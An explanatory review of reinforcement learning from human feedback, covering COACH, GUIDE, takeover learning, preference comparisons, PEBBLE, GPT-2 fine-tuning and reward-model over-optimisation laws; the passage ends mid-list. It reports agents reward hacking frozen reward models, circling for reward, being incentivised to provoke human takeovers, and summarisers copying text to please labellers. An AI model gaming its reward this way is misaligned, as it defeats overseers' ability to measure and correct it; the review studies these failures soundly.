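Q is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V is the expected return if it follows its current policy from the start. Suppose three actions have expected returns of 2, 6 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action's advantage is about +4, so it deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always takes the best one, the middle action's advantage is about −4. The best action's advantage falls toward 0 as it becomes habitual, so a trainer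 who follows this pattern gradually stops needing to give feedback.

COACH uses the rating to change the policy directly:

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s)

The symbol θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, α for the step size, f for the rating and π(a|s) for the probability of the action the agent took. The gradient ∇π(a|s) is the direction of change that makes this action more likely. Praise moves the policy in that direction, and punishment moves it the opposite way. Dividing by the probability gives feedback on a rare action a larger effect, which makes up for how seldom the agent tries it.

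Suppose the agent takes action A 90 percent of the time and action B 10 percent of the time, and α is 0.5. In a common kind of policy, where each action has a preference score, praising A raises A's score by 0.05, and praising B lowers A's score by 0.45. If the trainer praises both equally, A's score changes by 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.45 = 0 on average, so only the difference between the ratings affects what the agent learns on average. A generous trainer therefore does less harm to this agent than to one that accumulates reward.

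If each rating equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence under the same assumption for a version of COACH in which each rating affects a series of past actions. Real trainers can only estimate the agent's policy by watching it, and their ratings match the advantage only imperfectly. When a dog always takes the same detour, that detour has an advantage of 0, but participants in the dog experiment gave it an average rating of −18.3.

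MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. The trainer rated its actions with game controller buttons for −1, +1 and +4. The software shifted each rating back by about 0.2 seconds to allow for reaction time and spread it over earlier actions with decreasing weight. For ratings of ±1, this weight halved about every half second. For +4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could use that button to reward a long sequence of actions.

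The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball and moving back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. Each took less than two minutes, including the time to check that it worked. The trainer used a technique from animal training to teach the robot to approach the cylinder. They first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and finally pressed +4. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simpler behaviours. All the training was done by one of the researchers, a skilled trainer who knew the algorithm, so the results may not hold for members of the public.

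*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to neural networks that learn from raw images and tests it in Minecraft.

COACH does not fit a reward function, so training produces a policy but no learned reward that an engineer could inspect, compare with people's ordinary judgements or use to train another agent. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know whether the learned values are reliable and natural, because they can test only the agent's behaviour.

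### GUIDE: a continuous signal and a stand-in for the person

When people give feedback by pressing a button, they must decide when to press it, and the agent learns nothing between presses. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), people instead hovered a mouse over a window to show how well the agent was doing, which produced a rating for every time step. GUIDE treats each rating as a reward and adds it to any reward the task already provides. It shifts all ratings back by a fixed amount to account for people's delay in responding. The shift was two seconds for a bowling game and one second for two maze games, values the researchers chose by trying the games themselves.

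While the person gives feedback, a reward model learns to predict it. After ten minutes the person stops and the reward model provides the ratings instead. From then on the reward model cannot change, even if the agent starts doing something the person never saw.

Fifty people with no knowledge of the algorithm trained agents in all three games, which were bowling, a maze where the agent searched for treasure, and a maze where it chased an opponent. Each agent trained for ten minutes with human feedback and ten more with the stand-in for the human. In bowling, GUIDE did about as well as the other methods. In the mazes, agents taught by the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests had success rates up to 30 percent higher than the same learning program without human feedback. Across all 50 people, the success rate was up to 40 points higher than with an improved version of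 Deep TAMER.

The comparison with the program that had no feedback shows that human ratings helped. The comparison with Deep TAMER is harder to interpret, because GUIDE's agents also received the game's own reward and the Deep TAMER agents did not. The advantage may have come from this reward, from the continuous signal or from both. Zhang and colleagues present examples of the stand-in's predictions on new behaviour to show that its ratings were sensible, but these examples are weak evidence of how closely it matched each person.

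### Turning ratings into comparisons

The GUIDE reward model has to predict each person's exact ratings, which is a problem if their standards change. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) searched the recordings of the same 50 people for moments, at least 100 time steps apart, when an agent did nearly the same thing, and found that the ratings were often very different. They conclude that people praised exploration early on and later expected the agent to head for the goal. Careless ratings would produce the same pattern, and the data do not clearly show which explanation is right.

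Pref-GUIDE therefore keeps only the order of ratings that a person gave close together. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and compares every pair. If two ratings differ by less than 5 percent of the full scale, they count as a tie. Ratings of 0.60, 0.55 and −0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1 would become one tie and two comparisons in which the third rating is lower. If the person becomes stricter a few minutes later and gives 0.20, 0.15 and −0.60 for the same behaviour, the comparisons are the same. Ten ratings produce 45 pairs, so the method also gets more training examples from the same feedback.

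Ji and Chen fitted a separate reward model to each person's comparisons, then continued training the agents without human feedback. Bowling used five minutes of each person's ratings and 15 minutes of further training, and the mazes used ten minutes of ratings and 50 minutes of further training. With the 15 people who had scored highest on the cognitive tests, these reward models beat GUIDE's in all three games. With all 50 people, the new method did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game; careful ordering does not help much if a person's ratings are mostly noise.

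They had the 50 reward models vote on each pair and trained a new model on the average vote. This method beat both GUIDE and the individual reward models in every game, and in both mazes it also beat a reward that experts wrote by hand. It did nearly as well with all 50 people as with the top 15. Pooling everyone's comparisons instead worked better in bowling but worse in the mazes.

Voting is appropriate here because everyone was supposed to be teaching the same thing, so disagreement was probably error. When people want different things from an agent, averaging their feedback would hide a real disagreement. The short windows also never directly compare the agent's early behaviour with its later behaviour, so the reward model has to infer from overlapping situations whether the agent has improved overall.

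### Takeovers

Someone supervising a self-driving car is more likely to grab the wheel than to rate the car's steering. A simple way to use such takeovers is to give a reward of −1 when the person intervenes and 0 the rest of the time. An agent that takes future rewards into account then learns to avoid actions that lead to interventions. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action just before the penalised one is worth −0.9 and the one before that −0.81, so earlier mistakes are also penalised even if the person reacted late. But this reward doesn't depend on how the person drives after taking over. A car can also avoid the penalty by standing still, unless the person intervenes when it does. And if someone takes over at the last moment, the largest penalty may fall on an emergency stop that was the right thing to do.

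The opposite approach is to give a reward of +1 for everything the person does while in control. This fails because the agent collects reward whenever someone takes over, which gives it an incentive to drive badly enough that they always will. When Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023) tried this in a preliminary experiment, reported in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, the agent learned nothing useful, however much the person helped.

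Adding a reward of −1 for the action that the agent wanted to take would not solve this. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs to know what happened after an action in order to estimate its value, and the person prevented that action from happening. Proxy Value Propagation gets around this by setting the values directly:

1. During a takeover, record both the person's action and the action that the agent would have taken.
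2. Train the agent's value estimate to be +1 for the person's action and −1 for the agent's.
3. For all recorded steps, including those without a takeover, train the value of each action toward γ times the value of the best action in the next state. This spreads the information to situations in which nobody intervened.
4. Train the policy to choose the actions with the highest values.

These numbers are estimates of how good an action is, so the agent does not collect +1 each time someone takes over. An action that leads someone to take over gets −1.

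Peng and colleagues tested the method in several simulators. In one driving simulator, the agent trained for 40,000 steps, with a person in control for about 14,600 of them. It then reached its destination on new roads 86 percent of the time. The best reinforcement learning program with a hand-written reward managed 82 percent after a million steps, and three other methods that learn from takeovers reached at most 47 percent. The agent crashed about 77 times during training, compared with about 1,740 times for the same type of learning program without a person. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, training took 16 minutes.

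These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best saved version of each agent. Peng and colleagues also repeated the experiments with competing human-supervised methods fewer times, if at all. Their method assumes that the person can do the task well and pays attention throughout. They take a lack of intervention as a sign that the behaviour matches what the person wants, but the person may simply have looked away.

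A person can correct an agent without taking the controls. In *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), the person gives a direction such as "more to the left". A neural network learns to predict these directions, and the software uses its predictions to adjust an action repeatedly until the changes become small. During training, the software makes these adjustments in every second attempt, so the agent also explores on its own.

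Schiavi and colleagues compared directional corrections with good-or-bad ratings on a billiards game and on a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a goal without collisions. Ratings needed about five times as many labels as directional corrections to get the same results in billiards, and almost ten times as many in navigation. Full demonstrations needed 50 to 100 labels in navigation, compared with 350 to 500 for directional corrections. Programs provided the labels in these experiments, so the numbers don't include human delays or mistakes. Schiavi and colleagues used human feedback for a final navigation policy, which they ran on a physical robot.

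The same network can adjust a robot that has finished training. If its owner wants it to keep further from the furniture, they can give new corrections without retraining the original policy. This suits continuous feedback because people's preferences often become clear only once they live with a machine.

### Circling, forgetting and drift

An agent that circles earns more and more predicted reward without finishing the task, so engineers should track predicted reward and task completion separately. The easiest remedy is steeper discounting. Another is to make the task continue after the agent reaches the goal. In the loop example, suppose reaching the goal immediately returns the agent to the start. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal repeatedly is worth 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500, while circling is still worth 34.

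*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports that people successfully trained farsighted agents this way on simple tasks. The problem returned when the agent updated its estimates mainly for places near its current position, as it would have to in a large environment. A penalty for each step can also help. In GUIDE's maze games, the penalty is 1 and the highest human rating is +1, so the total for a step is never positive and the agent gains nothing by circling.

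An agent trained with TAMER can suddenly forget a correct behaviour when its trainer starts giving less praise. MacGlashan and colleagues taught the TurtleBot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many quick rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then rewarded it once, and it moved forward. The single reward was less than TAMER had predicted, so its estimate of the value of staying still fell below its estimate for moving forward. COACH avoids this problem because any praise makes the action more likely. If praise stops altogether, neither method updates the agent, but an agent that adds up rewards and counts silence as zero may give up the behaviour.

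An agent can also forget a behavior when its training data contains few examples of it. Peng and colleagues' driving agents sometimes failed to accelerate from a standstill, although people had shown them how several times, because these brief demonstrations made up a tiny part of the data. Drawing half of each training batch from takeovers and half from the agent's own driving fixed the problem. In another simulator, removing this even split cut the success rate from 73 to 33 percent.

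Drift is harder to detect, since falling or inconsistent ratings may reflect the trainer's tiredness, higher standards or satisfaction. One check is to show the trainer a clip they rated earlier, without telling them, among other clips of similar quality. If their standards have changed but they still rank those clips in the same order, comparing ratings within short windows should work. If the order has become random, stopping for the day is better than collecting more data.

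Engineers can also make the work less tiring. Peng and colleagues removed random variation from their agents' driving because people found the constant jitter exhausting to watch and correct. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues showed trainers either the agent's confidence or its performance so far, which changed how much feedback people gave and how well the agents learned. A reward model can take over before a person gets tired, as in GUIDE, but it will reproduce any careless ratings it learned from. Voting among many people reduces errors that differ from person to person, but it doesn't reduce errors they all start to make after watching the same maze for half an hour.

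## Learning from comparisons collected during training

Live ratings require a person's full attention, and the agent can only learn as fast as that person can watch. This works for a robot that learns to follow a ball in two minutes, but a neural network may need thousands of hours of practice to play a video game well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained such networks with a few hours of human judgement. They recorded the agent's behaviour, showed people pairs of short clips, and trained a reward model on their choices while the agent kept practising.

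### The three-process loop

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains its policy to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The software picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour. A person chooses the better clip, calls it a tie or answers that they can't tell, in which case the software discards the pair.
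3. The reward model learns to predict the answers people have given so far, and its latest version supplies the reward for the first process.

Because people judge a recording, the software doesn't have to guess which action a late button press refers to. It still has to work out which moments made a clip better, since people only say which clip they prefer. The reward model gives a number to every time step and adds up the numbers for each clip. An event that keeps appearing in preferred clips, such as the ball passing the opponent's paddle in Pong, therefore ends up with a high number.

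Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. For Atari games, they first played the game for five minutes. Their instructions, given in the appendix to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), were to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent got into its situation. These instructions suit a reward model that scores a clip only by what happens in it, although untrained people tend to judge by regret.

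### Turning choices into numbers

People supply only choices, so the engineer needs a rule that connects them to the reward model's numbers. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted totals for two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is:

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 3.0 and 2.0, this is 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4), or 73 percent. Only the gap between the totals matters, so 13.0 and 12.0 would give the same answer. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

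Training measures the reward model's error with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person prefers the first clip and 1.31 if they prefer the second. Training changes the network to reduce the average loss over all the answers. Surprising answers have more influence because the pull on each clip's total equals the probability that the model gave to the clip the person did not choose, which is 0.27 after the expected answer and 0.73 after the unexpected one. A tie counts as half an answer for each clip, which pulls the totals together.

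People also sometimes press the wrong key. If the totals are 12 and 2, the formula gives the second clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being preferred, so choosing it by mistake produces a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers are random, which changes the probability to 0.9P + 0.05. In the first example, this changes 73 percent to 71 percent and the two losses to 0.35 and 1.23. In the second, the loss from a mistake falls from 10 to 3, and the mistake has almost no effect on the network. But when the model is confidently wrong, a correct answer also has almost no effect until other comparisons narrow the gap.

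Comparisons between clips of equal length still cannot reveal a constant error in the reward for each step, the problem that could keep the delivery van from ever arriving. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to average zero. They also removed early endings from their tasks, because an early ending gives the agent a hint about the task. For example, when a simulated robot fell over, it got a penalty and the run continued. Without early endings, a constant error also cannot give the agent a reason to prolong a run or cut it short.

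### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Usually close to training on the built-in reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning in most games, but often below training on the game score |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot: backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright each time |
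| Half-Cheetah, a running robot: moving on one leg | 800 | Learned the behaviour |
| Enduro, a racing game: staying level with other cars | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time, but changes in the background confused it |

The contractors took three to five seconds per question, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. They judged less than 1 percent of the agent's behaviour. In an Atari game, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps of training, or about half a percent. The researchers estimated that the labels for one game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

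To see how much human error mattered, Christiano and colleagues also used simulated judges, which always chose the clip with the higher built-in reward. Agents trained with human judges usually performed slightly worse. In Q*bert, the agent with human judges never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

Human judges did better in two tasks. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and the agent learned more from their answers than from the simulated ones. The built-in reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. In Enduro, an agent that drives at random rarely scores because it rarely overtakes another car. People rewarded any progress toward passing a car, a form of reward shaping that they did without writing a rule. Their agent outperformed the same learning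 algorithm trained on the real score.

Hopper's backflip differs from the other results because the task had no built-in reward. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, in less than an hour, and judged the result by watching it. This is good evidence that a person can teach a behavior they could not easily write down or demonstrate, but weaker evidence that members of the public could do the same. Another limitation is that each result with human judges on the standard tasks comes from a single training run.

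Two more tests, both with simulated judges, support the choice of short clips and comparisons. In the robot tasks, training on single frames worked much less well, and matching the results from clips would have taken many more comparisons. In the same tasks, a reward model that predicted comparisons did much better than one that predicted each clip's total reward directly, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In the Atari games, where the software kept little more than the sign of each reward, neither kind of model was consistently better.

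### Why early feedback is not enough

In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, from an untrained agent. The resulting reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the two paddles returned the ball in the same pattern indefinitely. Human error cannot explain this, because simulated judges made all the comparisons. An untrained agent loses many points and wins few, so its clips contain little information about winning.

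In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested on nine games whether it is safe to stop updating a reward model once people have judged good play as well as bad. They first trained agents in the usual way, collecting new comparisons throughout. Then they took the reward model from the most successful run and, without updating it further, used it to train a new agent from scratch.

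The new agents never did significantly better than agents whose reward model kept changing, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. They found ways to raise their predicted reward that made their real score collapse. This probably happened because they tried behaviour that the first agent had never tried, where nobody had corrected the reward model's errors. A lack of good play in the data cannot explain it, because the frozen model had learned from a whole successful run.

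With live feedback, behaviour that exploits the reward model soon appears in the clips, judges reject it, and the model changes. The score sometimes fell temporarily as predicted reward rose, but Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. Continuous feedback therefore keeps correcting the reward model where the current agent is exploiting it, but doesn't make the model safe to reuse, because the protection may end when the feedback stops.

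It also depends on judges who recognise the problem. Most of the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues used simulated judges, which notice any trick that loses points within a clip. Human judges made mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of answers, but these did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge. The human judges' ideas about good play caused more trouble. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. The shaping that had helped in Enduro did harm here. Asking the same people more questions of the same kind would probably not have helped.

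Comparisons also give little information about how much better one option is than another. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a reward of 10 loses to a reward of 11 in the same way as to a reward of 100. The model can learn the difference between 11 and 100 only from other comparisons that link them. This affects whether the learned values are natural, because ordinary values include trade-offs. If a family would always rather lose a teaspoon than an heirloom bowl, that choice shows which loss is worse, but not how many teaspoons the bowl is worth.

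The experiments also tested whether recordings of an expert playing the game could help the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone, because an agent that explores at random rarely does anything that a person would prefer. The recordings gave the agent a starting point, and across the games they typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. The largest experiments used 6,800 comparisons per game, or about nine hours at 750 an hour.

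### Replacing stale rewards

A changing reward model can cause problems for algorithms that reuse past experience. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn from each batch of recent behaviour and then discard it. These algorithms can handle a changing reward but need a lot of practice. Off-policy algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them many times. If they also store each step's reward, that reward was calculated by the reward model in use at the time and may be out of date when the step is reused.

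Suppose an early reward model gives a robot 0.8 for lunging forward. People then watch clips of the robot lunging and falling on its face, and reject them. The updated model gives −0.3 for the same movement, but thousands of old lunges remain in memory with a reward of 0.8, and the robot keeps learning from them.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solves this by recalculating every stored reward whenever the reward model changes. Ibarz and colleagues had avoided the problem by storing no rewards and calculating them each time the algorithm used a stored step. In a test, a four-legged robot learned much less well when Lee and colleagues switched off the recalculation.

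PEBBLE also has the robot explore before people give any feedback. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and people can hardly say which of two clips is better. For the first 10,000 steps, the robot therefore earns reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The first clips people compare then show more varied and coherent movement.

In three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE performed as well as an agent trained on the true reward, using 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge. An updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method did not match an equivalent agent trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six tasks with a simulated robot arm.

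Lee and colleagues then acted as the judges themselves and taught Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had used 900, although nobody measured the two backflips on a common scale. Lee and colleagues also found that a robot called Walker could earn the maximum built-in score by walking on one leg. After 200 human comparisons, it walked on both legs. The built-in reward measured the result of walking but left out part of what people mean by walking, which a person could easily see.

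Recalculating rewards updates the agent's experience, but it doesn't correct outdated human answers. If the judges have become stricter, their early comparisons still influence the reward model. In the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers so that new ones would carry enough weight. This helps when standards change, but the model may also forget what it learned about behaviour that the agent no longer shows.

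### From clips to text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Half a sentence is harder to judge on its own than a half-second of robot movement, so people compared complete answers, and the reward model gave each answer a single number.

For each prompt, a person chose the best of four answers, so they didn't have to read a new prompt for every pair. The Bradley–Terry formula extends to this case by dividing the exponential of the chosen answer's reward by the sum of the exponentials of all four rewards. If the predicted rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the first answer has a 53 percent chance of being chosen. Ziegler and colleagues had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted during training as people got used to the improving model.

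The other change was a KL penalty for moving away from the original language model. For example, when β, the strength of the penalty, is 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the original model loses 0.23 points of reward.

The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves some variety. It also helps maintain qualities that the judges weren't asked to assess. In one task, people chose the happiest continuation of a story, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the continuation coherent and on topic.

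A programming error reversed the sign of the reward once and the sign of the penalty twice, so the penalty still worked. The model kept writing fluent text but was trained toward the lowest possible reward. Labellers had been instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggest that any labeller should be able to stop a training run, as workers can stop a Toyota assembly line.

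For changes of style, 5,000 comparisons were enough. People preferred the trained model's happy continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time, and collecting the comparisons during training brought no benefit. Collecting them during training did help with summaries of Reddit posts, for which 60,000 comparisons were used. People preferred the model trained with feedback collected during training to the one trained with early feedback in 64 or 71 percent of cases (the paper gives both figures).

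Labellers also favoured summaries that copied the original text, and the reward model learned this preference, which the researchers had not wanted. The best model mostly copied whole sentences, and people preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 percent of the time. But they liked its summaries slightly less than those of a program that just copied the first three sentences. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying because it was quicker than checking the facts.

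Because the comparisons were collected continuously, a careless labeller's answers might already have trained the reward model by the time the quality checks identified that person. The task was also ambiguous. When two of the researchers picked the best of four summaries, they agreed only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random choices.

### Preference-based training in 2025 and 2026

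*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses human comparisons to train robot arms to fold shorts, put toast on a plate and set a table. When one attempt at setting a table is faster and another is more careful, a single overall choice doesn't show why the person preferred one. The method therefore lets people name the qualities that matter, such as speed, carefulness or formality, and choose the better attempt on each.

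One reward model scores all the qualities. It receives the name of the quality along with the recording, so it can treat "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same. The software then scores every recorded attempt on each quality and trains the policy to reproduce attempts with given scores. To get good behaviour, the user asks for high scores. Across four physical and two simulated tasks, the method did 38 percentage points better than methods that used only success labels or overall comparisons. People can repeat the process as the robot improves, and add new qualities once the basic ones are no longer a problem. But the method records each quality separately, so it doesn't directly learn how much speed people would give up for more care.

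Ratings have also become a serious alternative to comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues train a reward model by taking one clip from each rating category and ranking the clips by predicted reward. The loss is the average squared difference between these ranks and the human ratings. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. The real calculation uses smoothed ranks, because ordinary ranks change in jumps and so can't be used to work out which way to adjust the network.

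With simulated feedback on six robot tasks, this method learned significantly faster than PEBBLE and three other methods on three tasks and reached higher final rewards on four. Each method received the same number of labels, although a person must watch two clips to make a comparison and only one to give a rating. In a separate study, eight people gave 100 ratings per task, using 4 to 12 categories. They found rating easy, and the method again did better than an earlier way of learning from ratings. Because they rated a fixed set of clips, the study did not test whether ratings stay reliable when an agent improves and people's standards rise, as happened to Ziegler and colleagues.

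Other recent work keeps the loop and changes where the answers come from:

- **Takeovers.** *OHP-RL* (2026) treats a person's interventions as preferences about how a robot should behave, and tests this on three tasks with a physical arm.
- **Other AI models.** In *SPEAR* (2026), a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, compares the clips, and the software selects pairs that it is likely to be able to tell apart. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), such a model gives ratings. Katkuri (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, has one rank several outcomes at once. The formula for this treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all, then the best of the rest. With predicted rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the expected order has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or 49 percent.
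- **Existing recordings.** Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a general reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot. They created comparisons without asking anyone, for example by pairing an expert's attempt with a failed one, or a video with a version that runs partly backwards. Robots trained with its help succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as with the best alternative.

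These substitutes make feedback easy enough to collect throughout training. They mostly measure whether the robot has completed its task or how another model rates the behavior. They are least useful for learning preferences that differ from person to person.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove performance guarantees for a method that collects comparisons in batches. In their experiments, the method was competitive with training on the true reward after few comparisons.

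Evidence from real people remains scarce. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on anyone but themselves. A small study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) illustrates how people's choices can differ from a simulated judge's. Five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with each clip's true score on the screen to help with close calls. A simulated judge would have chosen the higher-scoring clip every time, but for some pairs most of the volunteers chose the other one, because the robot in the higher-scoring clip looked clumsy or took an indirect route.

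## Choosing when to ask and keeping the reward accurate

Human answers are the slowest and most expensive part of the comparison loop, so engineers have to decide when to collect them. People asked too early spend their time judging behaviour the agent will soon abandon, but if the questions come too late, the agent may already have learned to exploit the reward model. The Pong agent that never tried to win points shows the danger of asking only at the start, because all of its comparisons were of an untrained agent's behaviour.

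### Why a fixed reward model stops working

Training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highly, so a fixed reward model ends up scoring answers unlike any that people judged. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites training runs at Anthropic in which answers became, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times as likely as they were under the starting model. For an answer of 250 word fragments, this requires each fragment to become only about 10 percent more likely, but the complete answer would almost never have appeared among those that people judged.

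*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes several ways this does harm. The mildest is random error. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus noise, and the two vary equally. An answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better, because half of its apparent advantage is noise. The reward model therefore overrates high-scoring answers, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, so this kind of noise cannot make quality fall.

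Quality falls when a pattern in the judged answers stops holding. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length. This improves answers until they are long enough, but then the policy keeps earning more reward by adding words that don't help anyone. Gao and colleagues think such failures cause most of the decline, and had seen trained models give very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

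Over-optimisation means training against a learned reward past the point where its score keeps rising but true quality falls.

### The over-optimisation law

Measuring over-optimisation takes far more human judgements than most researchers can afford, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They treated this reference model's scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then trained language models against the proxies and tracked the scores from both the proxies and the reference model.

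For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the results:

reference score = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy, and log is the natural logarithm. The number a describes how quickly the policy improves at first, and b describes how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. The starting policy has a score of 0. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, the formula gives:

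| Distance d | KL divergence | Reference score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 (the peak) |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 786 | 0 |

The peak is where the slope, a − b − b log d, equals zero. This gives log d = a/b − 1 = 2.33, so d is about 10.3. Beyond a distance of 28, the trained policy is worse than the one it started from. The proxy's score rises roughly in proportion to d throughout, so an engineer who watches only that score sees steady progress.

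Stopping a little early loses much less of the gain than going too far. At a distance of 5, the policy already has 84 percent of the maximum gain, with less than a quarter of the KL divergence at the peak. A better reward model also raises the maximum gain considerably. If b falls from 0.3 to 0.25, the peak moves to a distance of 20 and rises from 3.1 to 5.0. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller b but nearly the same a.

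More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the result, but going through the same ones four times did not.

The usual protection, a KL penalty, did not raise the peak. It made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping training early would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their settings, but it suggests that a penalty can keep a policy from going too far without making the reward model more accurate.

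Some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4 as the judge and finds that the same formula fits the results of such methods with half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

The law describes only the gap between the proxy and the reference. If judges prefer answers that merely look correct, the reference also differs from what people want, and this experiment could not detect that difference. Gao and colleagues also warn that the law may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, which theirs were not.

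### How far a fixed set of comparisons can go

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that, in a simplified model, the best possible gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL limit or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 therefore raises the limit set by the data by only about 40 percent.

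They tested this with a reference model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak quality and the plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so the test hardly separates the two. It rules out growth in proportion to the number of comparisons, which explained only 57 percent.

The theory also implies that the KL limit should rise with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons justifies about 0.7 more KL divergence. Engineers cannot apply that figure directly to reinforcement learning, because Aouad and colleagues tested two other methods: picking the best of many answers and directly reweighting answers by their scores. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than picking the best answer does for a similar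 improvement.

These slow returns apply to a fixed set of comparisons. All the comparisons in the experiment came from the starting policy, and the proof assumes that the engineer chooses the pairs without any information about which answers are better. The limit does not necessarily apply to a method that uses earlier feedback to choose its next questions.

### Offline, periodic and online collection

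Asghari and colleagues tried such methods on a language model with nine billion parameters, using up to 200,000 prompts with one choice for each. Their periodic schedule works better with shorter periods, but each period requires training a new reward model and a new policy from scratch.

The online schedule avoids this by making small changes to the existing models after every batch:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
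2. The judge chooses between two of the answers to each prompt.
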